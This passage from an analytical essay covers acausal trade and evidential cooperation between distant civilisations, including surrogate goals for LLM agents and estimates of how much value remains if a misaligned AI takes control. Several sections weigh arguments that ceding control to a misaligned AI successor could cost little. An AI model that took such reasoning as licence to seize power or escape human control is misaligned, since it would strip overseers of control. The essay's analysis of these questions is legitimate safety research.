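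Forethought gives several reasons why bad things might count for more than good things. One is the moral view that suffering matters more than happiness. Another is that terrible things might take fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to make up for them. On some views, there are also separate limits on how much value good things can add and how much bad things can subtract. A vast future might reach both limits, and if they are equal, its total value is zero however much good it contains.

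Forethought therefore recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires sacrifices, but doubts that a legal system could reliably prevent them and also be stable and acceptable to everyone. It also says it hasn't studied threats closely. Little has been published about them, partly because researchers fear that spreading the ideas could make threats more likely.

Cooperation on widely shared goods also creates a new target for threats. If each of a million galaxy owners would give up a ten-thousandth of a galaxy to prevent something they all hate, a threatener could demand up to a hundred galaxies. Owners who can't coordinate are harder to extort, because each would leave the others to meet the demand. In *Moral public goods are a big deal*, Forethought doubts that such threats would leave a group's members worse off overall than if they had never learned to coordinate,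 except possibly those who mainly want to prevent bad outcomes.

For example, suppose coordination would fill a galaxy with flourishing people but create a 1 per cent chance that someone carries out a threat. Most members value the flourishing at 0.3 and count the threat's being carried out as a loss of 1, so they can expect to gain 0.3 − 0.01 = 0.29. A member who values the flourishing at only 0.02 and counts the threat's being carried out as a loss of 10 can expect to lose 0.08.

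If many aliens share a concern about suffering, as Finnveden suggests, a threat to cause suffering would also work on more victims.

### Refusing, and committing late

The simplest defence is to refuse. In the example above, the collector has no reason to make its threat if it knows that the allies give in less than 9 per cent of the time. But it has to know this before it commits, and care about the odds. If it has already committed because it expected the allies to give in, they lose 0.3 by refusing instead of the 0.1 they would lose by giving in.

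Refusing to give in to threats can also provoke punishment. Baumann points out that a commitment never to give in makes threateners worse off, so they have a reason to punish agents who make that commitment, to discourage others from doing the same. They would direct the punishment at whatever those agents care about most.

Greenblatt proposed a way for agents to avoid racing to commit first. An agent commits in advance that, once it understands how it should have made commitments, it will act as though it had made them that way all along. It then doesn't need to settle its policy while it is still ignorant, and a rival that foresees this gains nothing by committing sooner. Greenblatt thought it wasn't obvious that this works, but that it probably would in practice.

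The idea assumes that a right way exists and that separate agents would recognise the same one, which the two AIs with different ideas of fairness did not. It also assumes that rivals predict the retroactive commitment before they make their own. If a rival didn't predict it, an agent that keeps to the policy has to let the rival carry out its threat, even though the policy came too late to prevent it.

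### Giving threats a harmless target

Surrogate goals are meant to limit the damage when prevention fails. Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the name in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two competing businesses. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob instructs the AI agent that makes decisions for him to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on those advertisements. Alice is then just as likely to get her way by threatening to burn the money. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses nothing.

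Similarly, the allies could put an AI in charge of their galaxy and make it as averse to a hundredth of the collector's galaxy going dark as they are to the misery. The collector loses the same 0.01 by leaving that region dark as by filling it with suffering people. If the AI gives in nine times out of ten, the allies' average loss from a threat falls from 0.12 to 0.09. If it gives in half the time, the loss falls from 0.2 to 0.05. Surrogate goals help most when agents often refuse, and they don't recover what agents hand over when they give in.

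For this to work, the threatener must believe that the AI really has the new goal. The goal must also not distort the AI's other choices, so Baumann suggests basing it on something that would hardly ever occur by accident, such as a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Finally, the new threat should be about as attractive to the threatener as the old one. If it is less attractive, the threatener will stick to the old one, and if it is more attractive, extortion becomes more profitable.

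That balance is hard to strike when threateners know things that their victims don't. Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models a threatener who alone knows how costly each threat would be to carry out. Suppose darkness would cost a particular collector 0.02 instead of 0.01, perhaps because it hates waste. If the AI gives in to either threat half the time, this collector will still threaten misery. The AI could make it prefer to threaten darkness by giving in to that threat more than about 54 per cent of the time, but collectors that already preferred darkness would then profit more from extortion.

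A surrogate goal may fail to deflect a threat when other people also care about the original target. In one of Baumann's examples, Alice's relatives also want her to live, but each of them adopts a different surrogate goal. A threat against one surrogate goal puts pressure only on the person who holds it, so a threatener may prefer to threaten Alice's life, which puts pressure on the whole family. An agent that has adopted a surrogate goal may also want to protect it with another one, and so on. Baumann suggests that the agent could commit to making no further changes, and thinks an updateless agent would not have this problem because it could follow the best policy without changing its values.

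Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat both kinds of threat alike. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a threat to burn money that would cost the threatener the same amount. Two approaches made models respond similarly to both. One trained the model on its own responses to the matching ordinary threats. The other used three separate prompts, in which the model detected a threat to burn money, translated it into an ordinary threat, and responded to the translation without seeing the original. Instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked much less well. The three-prompt approach had the fewest side effects on other tasks.

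The training experiments used GPT-3.5, now an old model, and the models could only give in or refuse. The results suggest that developers could build agents that respond in the right way. Convincing a threatener that they have done so is a separate problem, and a much harder one if the threatener lives in another galaxy and has to predict the agent.

### Norms between distant civilisations

The AI researcher Andrew Critch is more optimistic in his 2023 account of "acausal normalcy". He thinks people worry too much about deals, especially terrible ones, between one civilisation and another that simulates it. In his view, distant civilisations would do better to work out which norms nearly all of them could accept, much as moral philosophers try to do. They could reason about these norms directly, without using large amounts of computation to simulate one another.

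Critch expects these norms to include respect for boundaries. For example, a civilisation might need another's consent before entering its territory or interfering with its affairs. Civilisations that accepted a norm could support it by refusing certain kinds of trade.

If the norms ruled out extortion, the collector could lose trade by making threats. When the allies give in nine times out of ten, its threat is worth 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.089 on average, so a boycott would deter it only if it expected to lose more than that. A boycott wouldn't deter a collector that expected little from trade or didn't care what happened in other galaxies.

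The proposal also assumes that many civilisations would arrive at similar norms and that enough of those civilisations would act on them. Critch leaves much of the argument for boundaries to later work. He says that norms are not laws of physics, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey these norms.

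## Whether to favour a successor because others would do the same

The owners might have a reason to hand over their galaxy even if the new holder gives them nothing in return. If many civilisations face the same choice, and each yields to a successor that would have done the same in its position, agents who share the owners' values may gain control of other galaxies in exchange for this one. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explored this idea in a 2018 essay on when an AI that doesn't share its makers' values would still be morally valuable.

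By Christiano's standard, an AI is a good successor only if people should prefer putting it in charge to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of building an AI that tries to do what they want. If extinction counts as 0 and success as 1, a good successor has to be worth more than 0.9. He guessed that an AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about a quarter of the expected value that people lose by building one with the wrong values, but he said that more thought could move that figure to zero or above 90 per cent.

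Many people feel they should be happy for their AI descendants whatever they choose to do, as parents are for their children. Christiano thinks comparing an AI to a corporation is just as accurate, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. He also warns that developers may soon be able to make AIs that are very good at evoking sympathy, so our sympathy is a poor guide to which ones deserve control.

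He finds the golden rule more persuasive. He would be uncomfortable if the people of Earth took advantage of the people of Alpha Centauri, and he thinks our relationship with an AI might be similar, since we hold the power only because we got here first. He would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from the same range of possible civilisations as we did, but he accepts that there are almost certainly differences.

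### Trading places

Christiano's thought experiment removes most of those differences. A civilisation simulates an Earth-like planet instead of training an AI, and restarts the simulation until evolution produces a species about as intelligent as humans. When the simulated society is almost as mature as the civilisation that made it, its makers show it the real world and put it in charge.

This makes sense only if the simulated people would face less danger than their makers. Christiano thinks they would, because they would run on computers and think perhaps a thousand times faster than biological people. An ecological disaster wouldn't kill them, and they wouldn't think much more slowly than any AI they went on to build.

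If every civilisation did this, each would give up its home and get a new one from another civilisation that had simulated it, and all would avoid the 10 per cent risk of extinction. But some civilisations would accept a new world without giving up their old one. Suppose there are 100 civilisations, and half are willing to hand over control. Each one that keeps control has a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and handovers carry no risk.

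| | Worlds held by the willing | Worlds held by the unwilling | Empty worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yields | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| The willing yield to anyone | 25 | 70 | 5 |
| The willing yield only to the willing | 50 | 45 | 5 |

Civilisations willing to yield to anyone lose almost half of what they would have held. As a remedy, Christiano proposes testing the simulated people first and letting them take over only if they would have done the same for others.

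Even with this remedy, people may not want to trade their own universe for a place in someone else's, though Christiano doubts that this would make the exchange a catastrophe. Owners who care only about their own galaxy would disagree, since they lose it and get nothing they value in return.

### Finding out who would yield

A commenter on Christiano's essay points out that the owners need a successor that checks whom it yields to, not just one that is willing to yield. If a civilisation would pass its new world to anyone, putting it in charge is no better than putting a random civilisation in charge. It would also have yielded no matter what the owners did, so they gain nothing by rewarding it.

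The commenter pictures civilisations as points in a network. Each may build an AI that shares its values, go extinct, or pass control to another civilisation that faces the same possibilities. Suppose the chances are 30, 10 and 60 per cent respectively. If control passes only within a group of such civilisations, the chance that an AI sharing some member's values ends up in control is 0.3/(1 − 0.6), or 75 per cent. If half the handovers go to outsiders who never pass control back, the chance falls to 0.3/(1 − 0.3), or about 43 per cent.

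Christiano suggests that the owners let a simulated people out with a probability equal to their estimate of the chance that those people would follow the same scheme. This rule refers to itself, because following the scheme means letting out others who follow it. The commenter thinks theorists could probably deal with this complication, and is more worried about prediction. We understand little about how aliens might evolve or organise their societies, so predicting them could be about as hard as building an AI that does what we want.

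Simulating them exactly wouldn't solve the problem, because a civilisation can fully simulate only a society that uses less computing power than it does, and that society could in turn simulate only a smaller one. To yield to a society as large as their own, the owners would have to predict its decisions without fully simulating them.

Christiano is more hopeful. He argues that the owners could learn how people would respond to the results of an enormous computation by simulating people who believe they have seen the results. The owners could try many possible results and recruit some of the aliens to explain how their society makes decisions. He thinks someone could predict what modern human civilisation would do without ever simulating more than 100,000 people.

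If only a tenth of civilisations would accept the deal, Christiano estimates that the owners would need about ten attempts to find one that would. This assumes a reliable test. If the test is right 90 per cent of the time, then out of every hundred civilisations, 9 of the 10 willing ones would pass, but so would 9 of the 90 unwilling ones. Half of those that pass would be unwilling to yield.

A civilisation that suspects it is in a simulation can also pretend to be willing until it has control. To prevent this, the owners would need to provide a convincing sky and evolutionary record. The tests would create large populations that might suffer, which is another drawback for owners who care about suffering.

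### When the owners might be the ones in the simulation

Christiano presents the argument as following from updateless decision theory, but thinks a version of it should persuade a causal decision theorist too. The owners can't be sure that they are the ones running the test. They may be in a simulation whose makers are watching to see whether they yield, in which case yielding could cause the makers to let them out.

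Suppose the owners lose 0.3 by yielding if they are in the real world, but gain a galaxy worth 1 if they are in such a simulation. Yielding is then worthwhile if the chance that they are being tested is more than 0.3/1.3, or about 23 per cent. If the makers recognise sincere yielders only half the time, that chance has to be more than 37.5 per cent.

The chance could be far lower than that. Christiano calls simulating a civilisation a hideously intractable way to make an AI, and if most civilisations agree, few will run the test. The owners would also have to think that their makers were looking for this kind of generosity rather than studying them for some other reason.

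### Good here or good elsewhere

In response to the essay, Wei Dai divided good successors into two kinds. A directly good successor does things that are good by our values in our part of the universe. An indirectly good successor may do nothing for us here, but handing control to it is correlated with an AI that shares our values gaining control somewhere remote.

In the terms of the earlier formula, direct goodness is d + t − h. The formula doesn't include indirect goodness. An indirectly good successor can still do harm here. For example, pain might be an efficient way to control worker robots, and an AI that didn't mind suffering might build vast numbers of robots that feel it. Owners with universe-wide values would have to subtract that harm from whatever they gained elsewhere.

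The weight from the earlier section shows how large the indirect benefit has to be. Suppose the owners give a random civilisation's values a weight of 0.45. If the successor is certain to succeed by its own standards, handing over the galaxy is worth 0.45 to them, so they should do it only if their own chance of success is below 45 per cent.

With a 90 per cent chance of success, the owners would need a weight above 0.9. If they share 18 per cent of a random civilisation's concerns, as in Finnveden's example, their influence over agents with other values must be at least 88 per cent of their influence over agents with their own values. Avoiding a 10 per cent risk of extinction would not make up for a much weaker correlation. Christiano's standard is therefore hard to meet on indirect grounds alone, even if the owners can identify perfectly who would yield.

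An updateless agent might still meet it. If the owners chose a policy as though they didn't know which civilisation they would belong to, and so didn't know what they would value, they would have no reason to favour their present values and would choose the policy that filled the most worlds. But someone can be updateless about a coin toss without being updateless about their values, and it isn't obvious that anyone should give up their own values in this way.

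Christiano accepts that the answer depends on how far behind this veil of ignorance one goes. He is weakly inclined to care more about indirectly good successors. But he finds Dai's distinction hard to apply, because choosing without regard to one's own values might be the same as keeping those values and trying to influence agents who have different ones.

He doesn't think any of this is a reason to give up on building an AI that does what people want. He argues that even if people knew how to build a successor that was probably good, they should strongly prefer to keep control, because they could think for longer and still hand it over later. Handing it over now would be irreversible. He treats a good successor as a fallback in case an AI that does what people want proves too difficult to build.

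Nick Bostrom has since raised a consideration that could count against a long delay. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) discusses his argument that a "cosmic host", meaning the powerful agents whose preferences shape norms across the wider universe, might prefer that we build superintelligence. On the same argument, we have prudential reasons, and on some views moral ones, to follow those norms. But the host might not favour every kind of superintelligence. If it valued cooperation, it might not want us to build one that kept every star for itself.

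### Counting the same concern twice

Dai also asked Christiano whether he regards the golden rule as part of his values or as a policy that decision theory recommends. Someone who values aliens' interests for their own sake, and then adds decision-theoretic reasons for helping them, might count the same intuition twice. They could end up too nice, or too certain that they should be nice.

For example, suppose one of the owners feels that a random civilisation's interests deserve 0.4 times as much weight as her own. If this weight reflects only what she values, and her influence over agents with other values is a third of her influence over those who share hers, ECL raises the total to 0.4 + 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.6. But she might have arrived at 0.4 partly because she thinks others would do the same for her. If she would otherwise give its interests a weight of only 0.1, the correct total is 0.1 + 0.9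 × ⅓ = 0.4, the same as her initial weight.

Christiano replies that he had the intuition before he separated values from decision theory or made detailed judgements about either. Learning that decision theory explains the intuition would weaken it as evidence about his values, and learning that his values explain it would weaken it as evidence about decision theory. He adds that he might endorse some forms of double counting.

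This reasonably describes where the intuition comes from, but it doesn't settle which total the owner should use. If she believes that about half of the disputed 0.3 belongs to her values, she should start from 0.25, and ECL brings the total to 0.5. As Finnveden notes of his formula, ECL adds little for people who already care a lot about aliens' values, so this mistake can matter much less for them than for people whose concern for aliens rests mainly on the golden rule.

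### The values of distant AIs

Christiano's simulated people evolved much as their makers did. A misaligned AI usually has a very different history, so his argument may not work for the AI even if it works for the simulated people. Finnveden considers whether ECL could still give people a reason to care about what misaligned AIs want.

For example, supporters of a human faction A can spend their resources on fighting faction B for influence or on a project that both factions value. On some distant planet, supporters of B probably face the same choice about A. If A's supporters choose the shared project, A loses some influence at home, but their choice is evidence that B's distant supporters are doing the same, which would leave A with more influence there. Both factions also benefit from the shared projects.

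Finnveden thinks this argument works when both factions have universe-wide values and their supporters reason well about decisions. He doesn't find it very relevant to present-day contests, such as those between AI companies or between the United States and China, because these aren't mainly disputes about universe-wide values.

If a misaligned AI takes the place of faction B, the argument becomes more speculative. Letting the AI pursue its goals would be at least slightly good if many distant AIs that practise ECL shared those goals and our choice were evidence that they do something for our values in return. The AI that takes over doesn't have to return the favour itself, but agents elsewhere who would return it must care about its goals.

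Evolved aliens are better candidates for this kind of exchange, partly because they face decisions more like ours. An alien species about to build powerful AI has to decide how much risk to take and whether to accept a successor with other values, whereas a misaligned AI that already controls a galaxy has to decide what to do with the stars. The AI's choice would be more like ours if it were about to build a more capable AI and couldn't be sure of passing on its goals.

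The difference could be large. Suppose the owners care about nothing that either kind of successor wants for itself, so the weight depends only on relative influence. If their influence over evolved aliens with other values is a third of their influence over agents who share their own, they should yield to such aliens when their own chance of success is below 33 per cent. If their relative influence over misaligned AIs is a twentieth, they should yield to such an AI only when their chance is below 5 per cent. DiGiovanni's view that agents correlate much more with those who share their values would lower both thresholds.

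Finnveden expects an AI's values to deserve at most about half as much weight as our own. Even at half, the AI would fall well short of Christiano's 0.9 unless it also did something directly good.

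## How cooperation changes the cost of ceding control

If the collector takes the galaxy, the owners lose k − (d + t − h). In this formula, k already includes some of the effects of cooperation, because owners who kept control would trade too, and others would threaten them. Let k₀ be what they would achieve with no such dealings, t₀ what trade would add and h₀ what threats would cost. The cost of ceding control is then

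(k₀ − d) − (t − t₀) + (h − h₀).

Suppose the owners would achieve 0.7 on their own, gain 0.1 from trade and lose 0.05 to threats, so k is 0.75. The collector's rows of stars are worth nothing to them, but it has a one-in-four chance of accepting a hybrid good worth 0.4 to them, so t averages 0.1. If h is 0.03, the galaxy is worth 0.07 to them under the collector's control, and they lose 0.68 by ceding it.

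With no trade or threats on either side, the owners would lose 0.7. Together, these dealings reduce the loss by only 0.02, to an average of 0.68, because the owners would have got most of the benefits of the collector's cooperation from trade anyway. They lose 0.38 if the collector accepts the hybrid and 0.78 if it refuses.

### When everyone follows the same compromise

Under Oesterheld's ideal, every cooperator maximises the same weighted sum of values. If the weights are fixed, the owners and the collector would do the same thing with the galaxy, so it hardly matters which of them has it. A comment on *Acausal normalcy*, Critch's essay on norms between civilisations, similarly concludes that people's own values should guide their actions only slightly, because those values are one sample among countless others of what agents across the universe want. In practice, according to the Center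 on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, cooperators look at what all the value systems favour and do the part they are best placed to do, rather than working on whatever matters most by their own values.

For example, suppose ten value systems are equally common, and the followers of each control 100 of 1,000 galaxies. If everyone pursues only their own values, each system gets 100 galaxies' worth of value. If everyone instead makes a hybrid that gives every system 0.15 galaxies' worth of value per galaxy, each gets 150. If one galaxy then passes from its owners to the collector, who also makes the hybrid, it is still worth 0.15 to the original owners, so they lose nothing.

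The galaxy is still worth only 0.15 to its owners, whoever controls it, and they accept this because they gain more in the other 999. Owners who care only about their own galaxy would not have joined, since they would have given up 0.85 and gained nothing in return. The example also assumes that the collector understands the owners' values as well as they do. If the collector can only guess at those values, and its version of the hybrid is worth 0.1 to the owners, they lose 0.05 by ceding control.

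Part of the cost of ceding control returns if holders somewhat favour their own values. Suppose value grows with the square root of resources for both sides, and each holder weights the other side's values at w times its own. The table covers only what happens in this galaxy.

| Weight on the other side | Share given away | Worth to the owners if they hold it | Worth to them if the collector holds it | Cost of ceding control |
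|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 17% | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 45% | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

A weight of 0.45, from Finnveden's rough example, halves the cost. The cost disappears only when holders stop favouring themselves at all.

Finnveden gives another reason to care less about which universe-wide values win: a winner that came to accept ECL would have reason to benefit the losers' values wherever there were gains to be had. He thinks someone set on spreading one value system, such as hedonistic utilitarianism, should become somewhat more welcoming to others.

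### When weight depends on what one controls

Ceding control does lose the owners value if a value system's weight depends on how much its followers control. Suppose there are again 1,000 galaxies, but each system's weight is proportional to its followers' holdings. With 100 galaxies, the owners' side gets 150 galaxies' worth of value, or 1.5 for each galaxy it holds. If it loses one, its total falls by 1.5 to 148.5. Without cooperation it would have lost only 1, because each galaxy would have produced less of what the owners want.

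One reason to expect weights of this kind is that, under the Nash bargaining solution, they depend on what each party would get without a deal, which depends on what it controls. Oesterheld's suggestion that cooperators settle the weights before they know who will benefit is a reason not to expect them. If cooperators did that, the bad luck of one group of owners needn't reduce the weight on its values everywhere.

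But a fixed weight protects the owners much less against a policy of giving galaxies up than against losing one by accident. By evidential reasoning, owners who choose to cede a galaxy have evidence that similar owners elsewhere are ceding theirs too. If all hundred galaxies change hands in this way, nobody with power holds the owners' values any more, and other cooperators have no ECL-based reason to serve those values.

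The bargain in *Even if we lose, we win* also ties the losers' share to their chance of winning, so people still have reason to try to build an AI that shares their values. If value grows with the square root of resources, the bargain strengthens that reason when their chance of winning is below 25 per cent and weakens it when the chance is higher. Without the bargain, each extra percentage point adds 0.010 to their expected value. With it, going from 10 to 11 per cent adds 0.015, and going from 50 to 51 per cent adds 0.007.

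The essay also proposes a second aim, to make sure that any AI with the wrong values at least has diminishing returns to resources. The chance of achieving this determines how many worlds there are in which the losers get something, and the amount they get depends on how likely they were to win.

### When helping others is expensive

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a dispute between deep ecologists and people who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. If each side has an equal chance of winning a fight, and the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0, each can expect 50. If they instead agree to reduce suffering by the methods that least disturb what the ecologists care about, each side gets 60 for certain.

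If we plot every pair of results the two sides could reach, the curve bows outwards, so the compromise lies above the straight line between the two possible victories. According to the essay, the curve has this shape whenever two sets of values aren't complete opposites. But values that are merely unrelated can also leave little room for compromise. Rows of stars and happy people, for example, may compete for the same matter. In that case the curve is nearly straight, and an even split gives each side 50, which is what it could expect from the fight.

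If values are linear and the line is straight, a collector that favours its own values at all keeps the whole galaxy, and the owners would do the same in its position. Both t and t₀ are then zero, and the cost is k₀ − d plus any difference in threats.

Threats remain possible even when trade disappears. The collector must make a large sacrifice to give the owners something good, but it can produce something terrible for them with a hundredth of the galaxy. For owners with linear values, dealings between agents may therefore only increase what they lose.

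### Greenblatt's guesses about human and AI control

In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, Neyman argued that people working on AI alignment, himself included, hadn't thought enough about whether a world with an aligned AI would be better by their own values than one with an unaligned AI. He asked whether a misaligned AI would create a world whose value "rounds to zero" or one that still had substantial value. In a 2024 reply, Ryan Greenblatt tried to quantify both sides of the comparison, which few others have done.

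Greenblatt measured value against a future he controlled himself. Leaving trade aside, he guessed that human control would lose about a third of that value. For AI control he gave a figure of about a ninth. He also thought perhaps half the value of misaligned AI control comes from acausal trade and half from what the AI itself values. He called the figures for human and AI control "incredibly unconfident".

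He wrote that human control "only loses like 1/3 of the value" and then that for AI values it was "more like 1/9 of the value". This most naturally means that human control achieves two thirds of the value and AI control achieves one ninth. The second figure could also be read as a loss of one ninth, but he can't have meant that, because it would make AI control better than human control, and he gave the figure to show that he expected to like AI values less.

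These calculations are not Greenblatt's. Without trade, human control is worth 0.67 and AI control 0.11. If trade accounts for half the value of AI control, it adds another 0.11, raising the total to 0.22. That increase fits his separate guess that marginal gains from trade are worth about a tenth of the value of our universe. He didn't say how much trade would add under human control, and the comparison between human and AI control depends on that amount.

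| What trade adds | Human control | AI control | AI control as a share of human control | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.11 | 17% | 0.56 |
| 0.11 under either | 0.78 | 0.22 | 29% | 0.56 |
| 0.11 under AI only | 0.67 | 0.22 | 33% | 0.44 |
| 0.04 under humans, 0.11 under AI | 0.71 | 0.22 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 0.22 under humans, 0.11 under AI | 0.89 | 0.22 | 25% | 0.67 |

If trade adds the same amount of value under either holder, the absolute loss from ceding control to AI doesn't change. AI control rises from 17 to 29 per cent of the value of human control only because the same loss comes out of a larger total. Someone deciding how much to sacrifice to keep control should look at the absolute loss.

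The row with 0.04 under humans follows if trade moves an eighth of all resources to Greenblatt's values, whoever is in control. That adds 0.11 under an AI, which would otherwise use the eighth only a ninth as well as he would, and 0.04 under humans, who would otherwise use it two thirds as well. But humans might gain more from trade than an AI does if they were more willing to cooperate, or if more of their partners had values that Greenblatt likes.

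These figures include only the threats Greenblatt had already allowed for. Wei Dai, who gave more weight to threats and suffering, would give AI control a negative value.

### How much rests on the other terms

The loss is more sensitive to k₀ and d than to trade. Greenblatt might have meant that human control keeps a third of the value, not that it loses a third. This is less likely given his remark that his values are probably close to those of many other humans, but it would make the loss only 0.22. The two readings give losses that differ by 0.33, three times as much as he seems to expect trade to add.

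He gave several reasons for expecting human control to go fairly well. People naturally reflect and learn, and those who don't reflect probably won't care about using vast amounts of computation in other galaxies. Very rich people spend a reasonable fraction of their money on altruism and much of the rest on status, which doesn't seem to require the resources of other galaxies. He therefore guessed that more than half of the computing resources beyond our own galaxy would go to whatever people chose after careful, broadly altruistic reflection.

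Forethought gives a less encouraging figure. Billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, about 6 per cent of the $800 billion they could receive as income without touching their capital. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that much greater wealth won't greatly increase the fraction people spend on altruism. If human control were worth only 0.3, Greenblatt would lose 0.19 by ceding control to an AI worth 0.11. Trade that added 0.11 only under AI control would remove more than half of that loss.

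Estimates of d also need to be about the right kind of AI. Greenblatt pointed out that if an AI has seized power, its makers failed to give it values that would have stopped it. That makes other failures more likely too. His later post, *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, says that a takeover would probably make the future much less good even if it didn't cause human extinction. The post excludes AIs that gain power through deals with humans and largely keep their side. Such an AI might have a much higher t, since it has already honoured some agreements.

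*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* questions whether d is low. It argues that total utilitarians who favour aligned AI must show that aligned AIs are more likely than unaligned ones either to be conscious or to want to fill the universe with conscious beings. If neither were true, d might be close to k₀, in which case total utilitarians would lose little by ceding control, even without trade. This is a fair demand for evidence, but it doesn't establish that d is high. A conscious AI that wanted other conscious beings to exist could still want minds that achieve little by utilitarian standards.

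### When the alternative is someone else

So far the comparison has been with a future in which the ceding party, or humanity as a whole, keeps control. Sometimes that isn't possible. The owners might be choosing between the collector and a tyrant, or between the collector and an empty galaxy that aliens will eventually reach. They should then replace k with the value of what would happen if the collector didn't get control.

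Greenblatt thought control by misaligned AI would be considerably better than nobody ever making heavy use of other galaxies' resources (0.22 instead of 0, in the terms above). But he thought it would probably be somewhat worse than Earth never producing a space-faring civilisation, because aliens might then use the space instead.

Finnveden estimates that aliens would eventually reach all but about a third of the space that humanity could reach first. Even that third might not stay empty if humans died out, because intelligence could evolve again on Earth. He considers this fairly likely, since intelligence seems to have increased quickly in recent evolution compared with the time Earth has left. If the chance that intelligence doesn't evolve again is only one in three, the expected share of space that nobody would use falls to about 10 per cent.

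Greenblatt ranks AI control below leaving the space to aliens. If aliens would settle two thirds of the space, AI control at 0.22 is worse only if their use of it is worth more than 0.33 per galaxy. If they would settle nine tenths, the threshold is about 0.25. In either case, he would need to value the aliens' projects well over twice as much as what an AI does for its own reasons, unless the aliens' trades also benefit him.

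*Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (Soares, 2022) gives off-the-cuff odds that support a gap of this kind. Soares imagined a random alien species that had solved its own alignment problem taking over all the space that humans could have reached. His odds imply about a 46 per cent chance of a result at least as good as filling that space with lives like those of fairly happy people today, a 49 per cent chance of something less good but no worse than an empty universe, and a 5 per cent chance of something worse. For a misaligned AI, he put nearly all the probability on outcomes no worse than an empty universe but not much good either, with little or no consciousness in nine cases out of ten.

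The gap exists because evolved minds probably have more in common with one another than with AIs built by anything like current methods. Soares pointed out that this overlap can also make things worse, since aliens who care about conscious experience are more likely than an indifferent AI to create great suffering as well as great happiness. He still expected aliens to be much better than nothing on average, though far worse than humans.

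He also suspected that much of the value of alien civilisations might come from their meeting ours, and from the fairness of each having a share. That part of the value disappears if humans are gone. By human values, an alien galaxy could therefore be worth more next to a human one than in a universe where humans have lost everything.

Aliens might also lose the space left to them. Soares guessed that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If Greenblatt values galaxies under those AIs as much as galaxies under a misaligned AI from Earth, and others would settle two thirds of the space, then leaving it to them is the better choice only if galaxies under the aliens themselves are worth more than about 0.39 to him. Without the risk of misaligned AI, the threshold would be 0.33.

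The choice of decision theory can affect estimates of how much space others would take. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* examines the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis, which is roughly that other civilisations would end up using most of the resources humanity left behind. According to the series, people who give some credence to evidential decision theory, and treat their choices as correlated with those of their exact copies, may have to give this hypothesis significant weight. One possible reason is that most of the copies whose choices they count together would be in universes where civilisations are common.

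A human ruler can be a worse alternative than aliens or AIs. Suppose a dictator would spend everything on himself, and this is worth 0.15 on Greenblatt's scale. If neither the dictator nor the AI cooperates with distant agents, the AI is slightly worse, at 0.11. If only the AI cooperates, it is better, at 0.22. The ranking changes here because the cooperation is one-sided. A dictator who accepted evidential reasoning and cared even slightly about consensus goods might spend nearly everything on them, and would then be far better than the AI. A dictator who enjoyed torturing his enemies could be worse than empty space.

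MacAskill's lower estimate, that a future in which humanity survives will achieve 5 to 10 per cent of its potential, is not directly comparable with 0.22, because MacAskill measures against the best feasible future and Greenblatt measures against a future under his own control. If Greenblatt would achieve only a small part of what is feasible, both estimates could be right, and human control could still be several times better than AI control.

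### What this means for preventing extinction and takeover

Finnveden uses his estimates of unused space to ask how far ECL should change people's priorities. Someone who gives aliens' values no weight loses everything if humans die out before settling space. Someone who gives them a weight of w, as long as the aliens do well by their own standards, loses

u + (1 − u)(1 − w),

where u is the share of space that nobody else would use. (Finnveden discusses the cases without writing this formula.) With a weight of 1, the loss is just u, so preventing extinction is worth a third or a tenth of what it would otherwise be. At a weight of half, the most that Finnveden expects ECL to justify, the loss is 0.67 if u is a third and 0.55 if u is a tenth. He concludes that ECL is unlikely to make it less than half as useful to prevent extinction from causes other than AI.

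This reasoning applies to universe-wide values that are roughly linear. People who mostly want their families and their own civilisation to survive lose nearly everything in an extinction, no matter who settles the distant galaxies afterwards.

An AI takeover differs from other ways of losing the future because the AI may fill space that aliens could have used. Finnveden gives an example in which a species shifts effort towards preventing AI takeover. This lowers the risk of takeover by 0.1 percentage points but raises the risk of extinction from other causes by 0.1001 points. The species is very slightly more likely to lose its future, but in one case out of a thousand it leaves behind empty space instead of an AI. If controlling the space is worth 1 more than leaving it empty, the shift is worthwhile when empty space is worth at least 0.001 more than AI-controlled space. Empty space could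 easily be worth that much more if neighbouring aliens with agreeable values would use it.

Finnveden also thinks ECL is unlikely to reduce the usefulness of preventing misalignment by more than half. The weight given to an AI's values has the same upper limit. The argument mainly applies to AIs that have universe-wide values and accept ECL.

For example, suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that an AI is of the right kind, that its values deserve a weight of half if it is, and that its control is otherwise worth nothing. ECL makes its control worth 0.2 on average, so preventing a takeover keeps 80 per cent of its value. Whatever the AI does for the owners through trade is additional and counts in t.

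Finnveden notes that, for people who care about the long-term future, the main alternative to preventing takeover is preventing other kinds of extinction, and that ECL lowers the value of that work too, so the two effects partly cancel. With the figures above, preventing extinction keeps between 55 and 67 per cent of its value and preventing takeover keeps 80 per cent. ECL would then make preventing takeover 20 to 45 per cent more valuable relative to preventing extinction.
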